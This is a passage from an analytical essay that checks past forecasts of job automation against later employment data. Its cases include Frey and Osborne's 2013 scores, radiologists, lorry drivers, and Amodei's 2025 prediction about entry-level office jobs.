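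Arntz and colleagues argued that machines take over tasks but seldom whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day, while another spends half the week on the phone persuading customers to pay. Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper the same 98% risk. Arntz and colleagues instead used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. According to Coelli and Borland, the team first estimated how American workers' tasks related to the 2013 scores for their occupations, then used that relationship to calculate a separate risk for each worker.

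An invented example shows why this lowers the total so much. Suppose 50 of 100 workers are in occupations scored at 90% and the other 50 are in occupations scored at 10%, so half of all workers are at high risk. Now suppose only ten people in the first group do purely routine work and keep their 90% score, while the other 40 also deal with customers and drop to 60%. The share of workers above the 70% threshold falls from 50% to 10%, but the average risk falls only from 50% to 38%, because the 40 workers who left the high-risk group still score 60%.

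Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to show that differences between workers in the same occupation could account for the gap. Coelli and Borland, who were otherwise highly critical of the 2013 study, reached a similar view. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. If a group mixes jobs that are easy to automate with jobs that are not, everyone in it tends to get a middling score, and few people score above 70%. They thought the broad groups explained most of the gap. Both estimates depend on how finely the researchers could tell jobs apart, so the 9% may be too low and the 47% may be too high.

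The OECD published a new estimate in 2018. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* reports that the OECD gave 14% of jobs in 32 countries a 70% or higher chance of being automated, and another 32% a chance between 50% and 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the OECD's method therefore puts 46% of jobs at risk, almost the same as the 47% it was meant to correct.

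Arntz and colleagues also warned against treating even their 9% as a forecast of job losses.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013, when the paper came out, and about 156 million in 2023. The economy as a whole had not lost jobs, but the occupations with the highest risk scores might still have done worst.

Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Because employment depends on much besides technology, they asked only whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew faster. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result was clearer when they used the exact probabilities instead of the cut-off. Employment in an occupation scored at 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than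 in one scored at 0%.

However, economists already had a simpler way to predict this. Since 2003 they had sorted jobs by whether the work was routine and whether it was mainly manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, such as office and sales work, grew by only about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took these groups into account, the 2013 scores added no detectable information. They also point to personal care aides as a conspicuous miss, because the job had a score of 74% but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

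In a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) tracked employment from 1999 to 2018 in 27 occupations that widely read works on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of them, including fast-food workers and translators. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment overall (6.6%). Older software and the internet had already affected the other 17, including cashiers and telemarketers, and employment in those grew by only 2.7%.

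Setting some of his figures beside the 2013 scores shows how loosely the two matched.

| Occupation | Probability in Frey and Osborne | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −50.9% |
| Loan officers | 98% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +2.8% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | +13.7% |
| Labourers and freight handlers | 85% | +27.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32.0% |
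| Computer programmers | 48% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49.4% |

Telemarketers had the model's highest score of all 702 occupations and lost half their jobs, but the Bureau's researchers attributed the decline mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registers, which let people avoid the calls. They attributed the fall in programmers mostly to work moving abroad.

Handel also found that 81 of the 669 occupations he could track lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. He compared this with a "forecast" that total employment would fall by 47% in twenty years, which is not what Frey and Osborne had claimed. His data are strong evidence against that popular version of their estimate but weaker evidence against the original, because a job can be technically automatable for years before anyone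 automates it.

The OECD's 2018 risk scores did better than the 2013 scores when the OECD checked them against employment growth. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Yet countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth overall, and the occupation with the highest risk score, food preparation assistants, grew faster than any other except IT professionals. The brief does not report whether the scores predict employment growth better than the older division into routine and non-routine work, a test the 2013 scores had failed.

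Employment totals can hide displacement, since employers in a growing occupation may still be dismissing people who cannot use its new tools. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore estimated each occupation's risk of unemployment from the records of every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which gave the previous occupations of people receiving benefits each month. The 2013 scores explained about 0.1% of the variation in that risk. Arntz and colleagues' scores explained 10.7%, the best result for any single measure, and a model combining about a dozen measures explained 29.1%.

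This is the longest test of the scores, but it starts three years before the paper appeared. It also ends in the first year of the pandemic, when many waiters and shop workers lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. The combined model included measures of education and routine work, which can affect unemployment in many ways. Frank and colleagues found that exposure measures still improved predictions after controlling for skills, education, state and season. This suggests that technology played some part, but they did not establish how many people lost their jobs because of it.

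### How language models reversed the ranking

All of these tests end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Exposure scores produced since then reverse much of the 2013 ranking.

Frey and Osborne found that the risk of automation was highest in jobs with low pay and little education. They put the risk at 90% for roofers and 94% for short-order cooks, but 5% for mathematicians and 4% each for writers and application developers. They advised low-skilled workers to acquire creative and social skills. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for short-order cooks or dishwashers, and ranked mathematicians and writers among the most exposed.

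Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, measured the change by using several language models to break 1,961 work activities from O*NET into 15,817 small steps. A plumber's visit, for instance, includes taking down the address, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged pipe and sending the bill. They then grouped the steps by the similarity of their descriptions. On the 2013 scores, physical work with tools was the most exposed kind of work, and planning and design the least. On GPT-4's task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, planning and design was the most exposed, and physical work with tools the least. A randomly chosen planning activity has a higher GPT-4 rating than a randomly chosen physical one more than nine times out of ten.

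Only the two extremes of the ranking swapped, mainly affecting manual workers and professionals, and the rest of the new ranking bears little relation to the old one. But many clerical jobs score high in both. Data entry keyers and tax preparers were rated at 99% in 2013, and their work consists largely of the text and figures that language models handle well.

The reversal is partly due to a change in the question. Frey and Osborne asked whether computer-controlled equipment of any kind, including robots, could do an entire job. The newer scores cover language models, and count a task as exposed even if a person still does half the work. A roofer's low score today means that a language model can help little with the job, and doesn't show that a robot could never do it.

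The old ranking may also have been wrong about manual work from the start. Frey and Osborne named dexterity as a bottleneck to automation and did not expect engineers to solve it fully within a decade or two. Yet Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation. They traced this to the labels assigned by hand, in which dexterity made no difference. Many manual jobs were at the top of the list despite the theory behind it.

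The bigger surprise was how quickly machines improved at creative work. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that computers might soon be able to do much of a software engineer's work, but their model gave application developers one of its lower scores for automation risk, presumably because the job requires originality.

The two researchers revisited their estimate a decade later in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that AI had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks, but thought that work done face to face would remain hard to automate. They also expected AI to let less skilled people do work that once required specialists, which could hold down specialists' pay without eliminating their jobs.

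Gao and Huang conclude that an exposure ranking reflects the technology of its time and should not serve as a long-range forecast. A school-leaver who chose a career from the 2013 list would have avoided roofing and might well have become a programmer. Someone using today's list would do the opposite, which assumes that robots will improve less over the next ten years than language models did over the last ten.

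## Radiologists and lorry drivers, two occupations expected to shrink

Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations, but in 2016 and 2017 other forecasters concentrated on two, radiologists (the doctors who read X-rays and other scans) and lorry drivers. Each seemed to spend most of the day on one well-defined task, and computers had recently become much better at both tasks. Both occupations have grown since, at least in the United States.

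### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. It trains a many-layered network on examples. At a conference in 2016 he said people "should stop training radiologists now", and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the edge of a cliff. His reason, as quoted by Data Skeptic, was that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", although "it might be ten years".

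Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and that nobody objected. In 2017 the oncologist and health policy commentator Ezekiel Emanuel also said that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025).

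Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction, which was only about what the software could do, from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would soon adopt it and need far fewer radiologists as a result. An American doctor trains for about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so someone who started in 2017 qualified around 2022 and could work into the 2050s.

### Better software and more radiologists

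The software did well almost immediately. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of four qualified radiologists. But the test was much narrower than the job. It used 420 images, and the radiologists could not see the patients' histories or earlier scans.

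Breast screening provides stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure or to one in which software sorted the scans by risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that the radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* goes further and concludes that AI now matches or exceeds human radiologists.

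Adoption has been slower. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. The 48% includes radiologists who use even a single tool, such as one that moves urgent scans up the queue.

Meanwhile, radiologists became harder to hire. American training programmes offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly a tenth more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had about 260 radiologists when Hinton spoke and 400 by 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The article also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists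 will grow by 26% over the next 30 years. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated from its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed.

### Why hospitals kept hiring

AI models that read medical images can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them, because they may have learned clues peculiar to the hospitals that supplied their training images. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a neural network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a model can score well partly by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

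Having a doctor check the software's predictions does not always improve accuracy. In an experiment that Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the software alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. The Swedish trial may have gone better because the software's output also determined how many people would read each scan, instead of only informing their readings.

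American law also protects the job. Only a qualified physician may interpret a mammogram, however good the software is. Even if the law let software work alone, a hospital that used it this way might have to defend that decision in court if the software missed a tumour. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that health system leaders who share this view blame regulation, and point to cost savings and better results in breast screening. The article argues that AI is not ready. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Katz has a budget to balance and AuntMinnie is a news site for people who work in radiology.

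Payment rules can speed adoption as well as slow it, so wide use of a tool is poor evidence that it works. In the early 2000s Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, began paying extra when clinics used an earlier kind of software to help read mammograms, and most clinics adopted it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found that it had not made radiologists more accurate.

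These obstacles help to explain why half of radiologists don't use AI, but not why hospitals need more radiologists than before. Part of the reason is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time reading images, according to Slashdot's summary, and most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration. If software halved the reading time, it would save 18% of the working day. A hospital with 100 radiologists could then manage with 82, or keep all 100 and handle about 22% more scans.

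American hospitals performed about 62 million CT scans a year in the mid-2000s and about 93 million in 2023. Digital images had replaced film, which made each scan quicker to read, but the population was also ageing and doctors were finding new uses for scanning. It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from faster reading. AI probably explains little of it so far, because so many radiologists work without it.

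In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" as well as more accurate. His correction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals still have to train the ones who will work with the software.

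### How driving went from safe to threatened

Forecasters first made the opposite mistake with driving, underestimating what computers could do. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not do. An American driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge speeds, gaps, pedestrians and what other drivers are about to do. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that covered all this.

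Recent evidence supported them. In March 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over a desert course of about 142 miles, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven miles.

Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles. Engineers had found a way to do without written rules, though Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could write them down. *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, explains that machine learning lets people train a computer to drive or recognise faces without fully describing the steps.

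Google's cars still had a person at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix ten years later, in 2020.

### The forecasts for lorry drivers

By 2016 opinion had reversed. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published in December 2016, estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. President Obama's economic advisers listed the occupations that consist mainly of driving and estimated what share of jobs in each was at risk, given its other tasks. They estimated 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, because somebody has to look after the children, and 80% to 100% for drivers of heavy lorries, or 1.34 to 1.68 million jobs.

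The advisers did not subtract new jobs the technology might create, and they warned that the changes could take "years or decades". In its summary, the White House said the evidence did not allow specific predictions, but that drivers and cashiers were likely to lose their jobs or see them restructured.

The International Transport Forum did give dates, in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Driverless lorries on long-distance routes | Driverless lorries in cities |
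|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None on public roads for 20 years | None for 20 years |
| Conservative | A few routes from 2030 | A few cities from 2033 |
| Regulated | All routes from 2028 | From 2030 |
| Disruptive | Half of routes from 2021, then more | About half from 2022, then more |

It then calculated how many drivers each scenario would require:

drivers = kilometres driven × drivers per kilometre × (1 − driverless share)

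The United States had 8.1 drivers for every million kilometres travelled by heavy lorries. At that rate, 300 billion kilometres a year would need about 2.4 million drivers. If driverless lorries covered 60% of the distance, the rest would need about 970,000 drivers.

In the Regulated and Disruptive scenarios, 3.4 to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million driving jobs projected for 2030 across the United States and Europe would disappear. Fewer drivers, a little over 2 million, would be displaced, because many would have retired by then and news about driverless lorries would have put off some recruits. The Forum thought that driverless operation could also cut hauliers' costs by about 30%, which would increase demand for freight and therefore for drivers on the routes that still needed them. It acknowledged that its estimates left out this important effect.

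The Forum described its scenarios as "not probabilistic forecasts", but the publicity focused on those in which driverless lorries were adopted quickly. The International Road Transport Union, which had helped pay for the study, announced in *Driverless trucks* (2017) that automated lorries could reduce demand for drivers by 50% to 70% by 2030.

Urbanism Next's *Driverless?* summarises a report which found that autonomous lorries could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers in America, far below the White House's figure of 1.34 million. The lower estimate was based on the view that computers are best suited to motorways, and that people would still have to drive on local streets and do the tasks other than driving. Like the OECD's reply to Frey and Osborne, it allowed for differences between workers with the same job title.

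Many people in the industry expected driverless vehicles very soon. The Forum cites a 2014 survey of 220 self-described experts, whose median forecast was that vehicles able to drive themselves on American motorways would be in use by 2020. Ford announced that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2021, but gave up on that kind of car in 2022.

### Driverless lorries and taxis in 2026

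The number of lorry drivers rose, as did employment in several of the threatened occupations in Handel's study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.68 million drivers of heavy lorries in May 2015, with average pay of $42,500. By May 2023 there were 2.04 million, earning an average of $55,990. OfficeBlues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, which reproduces the Bureau's data, gives 2.06 million for May 2025, 23% more than in 2015. According to Wagedex, median pay for these drivers rose by 29.6% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation.

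Employment of lorry drivers has grown very little since 2023, but there are too few driverless lorries to be the reason. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without drivers on public roads in 2025 and had five driverless lorries in regular service that autumn (Trucking Dive, 2025).

Aurora (2026) announced in February that it was tripling its network to ten routes, counting each direction separately, with lorries running between cities such as Dallas, Houston, El Paso and Phoenix. It says that driverless lorries can nearly halve the journey time on long routes because they do not need rest breaks. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that the company had covered 440,000 miles by June and that the haulier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 lorries equipped with its system. By the Forum's figures, an American lorry driver covers about 76,000 miles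 a year, so Aurora's total is what about six drivers would cover in a year.

The business is still tiny. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora had revenue of $2 million and lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The company expected to have a couple of hundred lorries by the end of the year.

Its rivals are further behind. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that in September Kodiak's lorries were completing the Dallas–Houston run without help from the safety observer on board, whom the company planned to remove by the end of the year. Volvo and Waabi began carrying customers' freight on the same route in October, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026).

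Paxton lists many companies that tried to develop driverless lorries earlier and failed. Starsky Robotics and Locomation closed, TuSimple retreated from the United States, and Waymo and Uber abandoned lorries. A driverless vehicle must rarely fail catastrophically, which is hard to achieve on motorways because a heavy lorry at that speed needs a long distance to stop. Engineers had expected motorways to be easier than city streets, as they are for human drivers.

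Lorry drivers also have duties besides driving. When a lorry breaks down, the law requires someone to put out flares or similar warnings, which is impossible if nobody is on board. Paxton describes this requirement as one of the major obstacles to Aurora's expansion, and the company had to develop warning lights that work without a person.

Driverless taxis are further along than driverless lorries. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025 and provided several hundred thousand paid rides a week. By October 2026, driverless taxis were slowly becoming commonplace while driverless lorries were still rare, according to Herger's *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (2026). But companies still miss their dates. Uber began testing taxis without safety drivers in four Californian cities in November 2026, but AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) reports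 that it had postponed the public launch from 2026 to early 2027.

### Which parts of the forecasts failed

Hinton's capability forecast did best. Software outperformed radiologists at one task within a year, which is enough if the forecast is read narrowly. A broader reading requires software to outperform them on whatever scans a hospital produces, and it had not done so by 2021. His outer date was 2026, and if Knowable is right about current systems, he met it. If not, Mullins's 30% tolerance would give him until 2029. Hinton did not forecast adoption, but nine years later about half of American radiologists were using AI in some form. His advice also implied a forecast of AI's effect, but that was wrong in direction, so it cannot be measured in years early.

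The experts surveyed in 2014 expected lorries to be able to drive themselves about five years earlier than they could. In the Forum's Disruptive scenario, the first driverless lorries would arrive in 2021, four years before Aurora's did, and would run on half of all long-distance routes. In 2026, driverless lorries run on a handful of American routes. The Conservative scenario was too late, with no driverless lorries on public roads until 2030.

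The Forum's job-loss figures are for 2030, so they have not yet been proved wrong. But even if each driverless lorry replaced three people, eliminating 3.4 million jobs would take more than a million lorries. Production of Aurora's new model is due to reach about 1,000 in 2027. The White House estimate had no date, so it can't be scored, although the occupation estimated to be most at risk among employees has gained nearly 400,000 jobs.

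Levy and Murnane gave no date either. Their claim about what computers could do looked doubtful after six years and was clearly wrong after sixteen, but anyone who became a lorry driver in 2004 because of it would still have had at least two decades of work.

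## The 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would go

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other professions. His forecast is easier to check than Hinton's advice or the White House's estimate for drivers because it includes an unemployment rate and a time limit.

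Those dates run from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. By early December 2026 only six months of that period had passed, so nobody can give the forecast a final score. Nothing like it has happened yet, but a forecast of "one to five years" is still right if the event happens in the fifth. Mullins's method would allow no extra time after May 2030. A strict scorer might not count the forecast at all, since it says only that AI "could" do this.

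The forecast unemployment rate would be unusually high. In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.0% of the labour force. A rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed, and 20% about 34 million. Since monthly records began in 1948, the rate has reached 10% only in the early 1980s, in October 2009, and in the spring and early summer of 2020, when it peaked at 14.8%.

The forecast about jobs is harder to check, because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. By one recent estimate, the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs in total. If a quarter of those are entry-level, halving the entry-level jobs would eliminate about 4 million. Even if everyone affected kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only a little over two percentage points. For unemployment to reach 10%, AI would have to eliminate many other jobs too,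 unless "white-collar" is defined much more broadly or the lost wages reduce spending enough that other people lose their jobs, as the Triple Revolution committee feared in 1964.

Amodei based the forecast on how fast AI was improving. In May 2025 people mostly used Anthropic's models to help with their work, but he expected companies to use them to do the work itself in "as little as a couple of years or less". According to Axios, he and others feared that managers would notice the savings almost all at once, stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff. The interview contains no calculation of how many employers would do this or how quickly. Hinton went wrong at the same step, in predicting what effect AI would have from what it could do.

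### What Amodei and Altman said later

Amodei repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but changed two words. In the version quoted that month in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he thought AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much vaguer than "wipe out", since a worker can keep a job that AI disrupts. He also thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, so he evidently expected its effect on jobs to take longer than the technology.

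In May 2026 Amodei sounded more optimistic. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox at an appearance in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. For employment to stay level, however, customers would have to want ten times as much of the product. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which might cause "big disruption".

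A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was gloomier again. He saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", though he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom", and he gave no number or date. In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) planned for three scenarios, with unemployment of about 5% in the mildest and 10% in the next, and admitted that it could not confidently forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead. In September, Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported on Anthropic's outline of three levels of disruption to the US job market. The headline figure, one in five white-collar jobs lost in four years, is not necessarily milder than the original forecast. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, losing half of those would remove only one in eight white-collar jobs.

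Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has revised his views more openly. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He explained that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to writing some replies himself. He cited no employment figures and did not rule out serious job losses in the future.

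Amodei and Altman both have a lot of money at stake. A warning that AI can replace half of junior staff is also a claim about how good Anthropic's products are, and Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting them. Critics accused him of hype. He replied that they should consider what would happen if he was right, and suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic money. Lichtenberg thinks the softer message of May 2026 may reflect new evidence, or may have been politically useful while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The May 2026 event was also a briefing on Anthropic's products for banks, which may prefer to hear about productivity than about mass dismissals. Altman's reassurance came as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion.

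### The American job market in late 2026

There has been no wave of layoffs. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later. Employers laid off about 1% of their staff in September 2026. According to Goldman Sachs figures cited in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to early November, the lowest on record. Goldman Sachs still expects AI to displace more workers after 2027.

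Hiring has been weak, however. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4% of total employment. In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, though economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000.

Office employment has done worse than other employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. The researchers extended the 2005–19 growth trend in white-collar employment to 2026 and got 33.4 million jobs. There were actually 31.9 million, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" because employers had never hired them.

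The 1.5 million figure is the gap between a trend line and the actual number of jobs, so it depends on the years used to draw the line. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. An ageing population and lower immigration also slow job growth, but they don't explain why office jobs fell while other jobs increased. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. Its purpose is to help workers whom AI displaces, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners.

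### Why unemployment can stay low when hiring slows

The unemployment rate depends on how many people enter and leave unemployment each month. It is stable when the numbers are equal:

share of workers becoming unemployed × number employed = share of unemployed finding work × number unemployed

If *s* is the first share and *f* the second, the stable rate is:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Suppose 1.2% of workers become unemployed each month and 28.8% of unemployed people find a job. The unemployment rate is then 1.2 / (1.2 + 28.8), or 4%. If employers become cautious, they might hire only 24% of the unemployed each month but also dismiss fewer people, so that 1.0% of workers become unemployed. The rate is then 1.0 / (1.0 + 24), which is still 4%. Workers are less likely to lose their jobs, but unemployed people take longer to find one. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market.

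Graduates can also miss out on a first job without counting as unemployed, for example by going back to university or putting off the search. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the labour force. Layoffs did not drive the fall, and neither did unemployed people finding it harder to get work.

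Retirement reduces the number of jobs the economy needs to create. If a firm with 100 employees loses ten to retirement and hires five, it has cut its staff by 5% without dismissing anyone. When the population is ageing and few immigrants are arriving, there may be too few new jobseekers for the unemployment rate to rise.

The group most affected is also small. If 2.5 million people in their early twenties would normally work in highly exposed occupations, and AI leaves a fifth of them without a job, that is 500,000 people. Even if all of them were looking for work, they would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

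### The Stanford study of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records show the age, occupation and employer of millions of workers. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment in each group by age.

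A simple comparison between exposed and unexposed occupations could mislead, because some employers have a great many exposed jobs. If software companies had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI, programmers' jobs would disappear and AI would get the blame. The researchers therefore also compared exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. In simplified form, for each age group:

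log(expected employment) = firm's usual number in that exposure group + firm's overall change that month + effect of exposure that month

The second term absorbs anything that affects all of a firm's young employees equally, such as a lost contract. For example, if a firm has 10% fewer young people in its least exposed jobs and 25% fewer in its most exposed ones, only the difference counts as an effect of exposure. On this measure, the November 2025 version of the study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers had remained stable.

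The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* covers the period to June 2026 and gives a gap of 19%. This figure measures something different from the earlier one, because it is a simpler comparison between young people in more and less exposed occupations. On that simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

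A 19% gap measures how far employment in the exposed group has fallen behind the less exposed group, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. Suppose each group had 100 young workers when ChatGPT appeared, and the less exposed group has since grown to 110. The exposed group would then have 19% fewer than 110, or about 89. Of the difference of about 21 jobs, 11 are jobs the exposed group lost and 10 are jobs it would have added if it had grown as fast as the other group.

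Three other results in the revision fit an explanation based on AI. Employers mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissing more people. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

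The researchers are cautious about the cause and call their results "early, descriptive indicators". They report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also found no widespread displacement across the economy. According to Huxiu, the results in the new version depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring.

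### Studies that find little or no effect

Economists who look at the whole workforce generally find little effect from AI. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations. Their index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a town goes from 60 clerks and 40 nurses to 55 clerks and 45 nurses, the index is 5%. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the index rose only slightly faster than it had when the internet was spreading, and the faster change had begun in 2021, before the release. A large effect on one small age group would barely move this index, so the result is compatible with the Stanford study.

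The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who used AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in either comparison, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, too little for most employers to need fewer people. The data end in 2024, though, before companies widely used AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

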